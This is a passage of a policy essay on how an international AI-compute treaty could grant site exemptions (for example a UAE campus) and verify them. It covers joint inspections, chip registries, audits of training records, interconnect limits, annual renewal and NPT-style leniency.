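The exemption criteria could easily be written to fit countries chosen in advance. If they required an American operator, a mutual defence agreement or a $10 billion investment, Brazil would see which countries they were meant for. Letting the United States certify applicants would raise the same suspicion, even if the published conditions were fair. An agency with staff from several regions would be more credible, but the United States and China would both want a veto over it.

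### Inspections that include Chinese experts

Each exempt site could have a permanent inspection team of Chinese, American and third-country experts. The host would admit the team as a condition of the exemption, so China would not need the Executive Council's consensus for each visit. The team could answer some questions much better than others.

| Question | What inspectors could use now | What is not ready |
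|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Counts, cameras and seals | Tamper-resistant chips that report their location |
| Who owns them? | Sales contracts and company records | A complete international chip registry |
| Who uses them remotely? | Customer accounts, payments and interviews | A reliable way to find the real user behind a front company |
| Are they training a model? | Site access, activity records and limits on network connections | Trusted facilities for checking samples, and secure monitoring hardware |

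*Location* is the easiest to establish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Several servers could also roughly locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But each chip would need a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

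*Ownership* and *remote use* are mostly matters of record-keeping. Belfield proposes a registry with a unique identifier for every advanced chip, backed by random audits. The registry could show that G42 owned a chip, but not that a small company in Dubai was renting it for a laboratory in San Francisco. To find that out, inspectors would have to compare customer accounts with payments and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many such questions.

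*Training* is harder to detect. The operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the records. They would then calculate whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden run. On a campus with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 96 percent of a month's capacity, so inspectors would probably find it even with a rough audit. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 1 percent, so under the strict limit in the Scher draft, inspectors would have to account for almost all of the campus's chip time.

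Rerunning jobs would also expose company secrets, unless the reruns took place in a data centre that both powers trusted. Scher and Thiergart call such facilities a "tall order" and say work on them must begin early.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In one version, 128 chips could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the site. Each group could answer customers' questions, but the groups could not easily combine for a large training run. At the speeds assumed earlier, 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24, so the method would suit a loose training limit much better than a strict one.

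Even under a loose limit, slow connections might not be enough. Developers also improve models by having them attempt many problems and then training them on the results. Much of that work is inference, which separate groups of chips can do. Better methods for training across slow connections would weaken the limit further.

Another possibility is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could record samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicated with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. In July 2026 Friedman reported that Plan A's own verification assessment still listed core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started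 or not on track.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A's verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, or $30 million to $300 million for a $30 billion campus.

Chinese inspectors could weaken China's strategic reason to defect by showing that an exempt site was not secretly training AI models. If the site was violating the treaty, the inspectors would give China evidence it could use without exposing its spies. But if the exemption openly allowed large training runs, inspection would only confirm that the United States had an advantage.

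OpenAI and Washington would worry that inspectors might steal model weights or map the site for an attack. Inspectors could do much, but not all, of their work without access to code. The Emirates would have to admit officials from both powers to an important national project, and Beijing would have to admit Americans to its partners' sites. Any of these governments could bar inspectors during a crisis, when the other side would need them most. The treaty should therefore suspend the exemption automatically if inspectors lose access for more than a few days.

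### Exemptions that both powers must renew

An exemption could end after a year, returning the site to the ordinary limits, unless both the United States and China renewed it. China could then accept 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi without accepting whatever the Emirates built next, which would reduce its incentive to leave the treaty before a larger campus opened.

An expiry date on the exemption would affect all three of China's grounds for defecting. China would have agreed to the exemption for a fixed period, so it could not easily call the exemption a breach or an unfair surprise. Continued use above the ordinary limit after that period would be a clear violation. But the period would have to be short, and the exemption would need a chip limit, because a large site could finish many forbidden runs before the first annual renewal.

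An annual vote in Beijing on the exemptions would mostly hurt the partners that rely on them. Investors expect to use a data centre for years, and few would want its value to depend on that vote. G42 already accepts some of this risk, because its current American chip approvals expire in April 2027. But Washington has an interest in renewing those approvals, whereas China might demand chip sales or a concession on Taiwan in return for each renewal.

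Temporary exemptions can also become permanent. In 1979 European governments feared that the temporary limits on cruise missiles would last, partly because short agreements acquire a legitimacy that makes them hard to cancel. China would have the same fear about an AI exemption. After three renewals, thousands of businesses might rely on the Abu Dhabi campus, and Washington could say that closing it would be irresponsible. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring the operator to show every year that it could move essential services elsewhere.

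### Leniency as the price of joining

These remedies could be so demanding that partners would stay out of the treaty. Suppose the Emirates would join if allowed 250,000 exempt H100-equivalents under inspection, but would otherwise build 1.25 million with no inspection. China would be better off with the exemption. The exemption would look like a loss for China if compared with perfect compliance, but the Emirates would not have agreed to that.

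The NPT gained members in a similar way. Several Western European states did not want the IAEA to replace their own nuclear inspection system, Euratom, so they negotiated a special arrangement that kept Euratom's inspectors involved. Japan then delayed ratifying the treaty until 1976, after securing comparable treatment for its own system. The leniency toward Euratom led to Japan's matching demand, but it also helped bring these advanced industrial economies into the treaty.

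How much leniency a partner can demand should depend on what it could do outside the agreement. The Emirates need American chips, so the United States could refuse to supply a data center campus that rejected the common limits. The Netherlands has more leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan, the main maker of AI chips, has even more. The agreement might not work without a concession to the Netherlands or Taiwan, but the same concession to the Emirates would be harder to justify as necessary. China could reasonably ask the United States to show that it had first tried withholding the chips.
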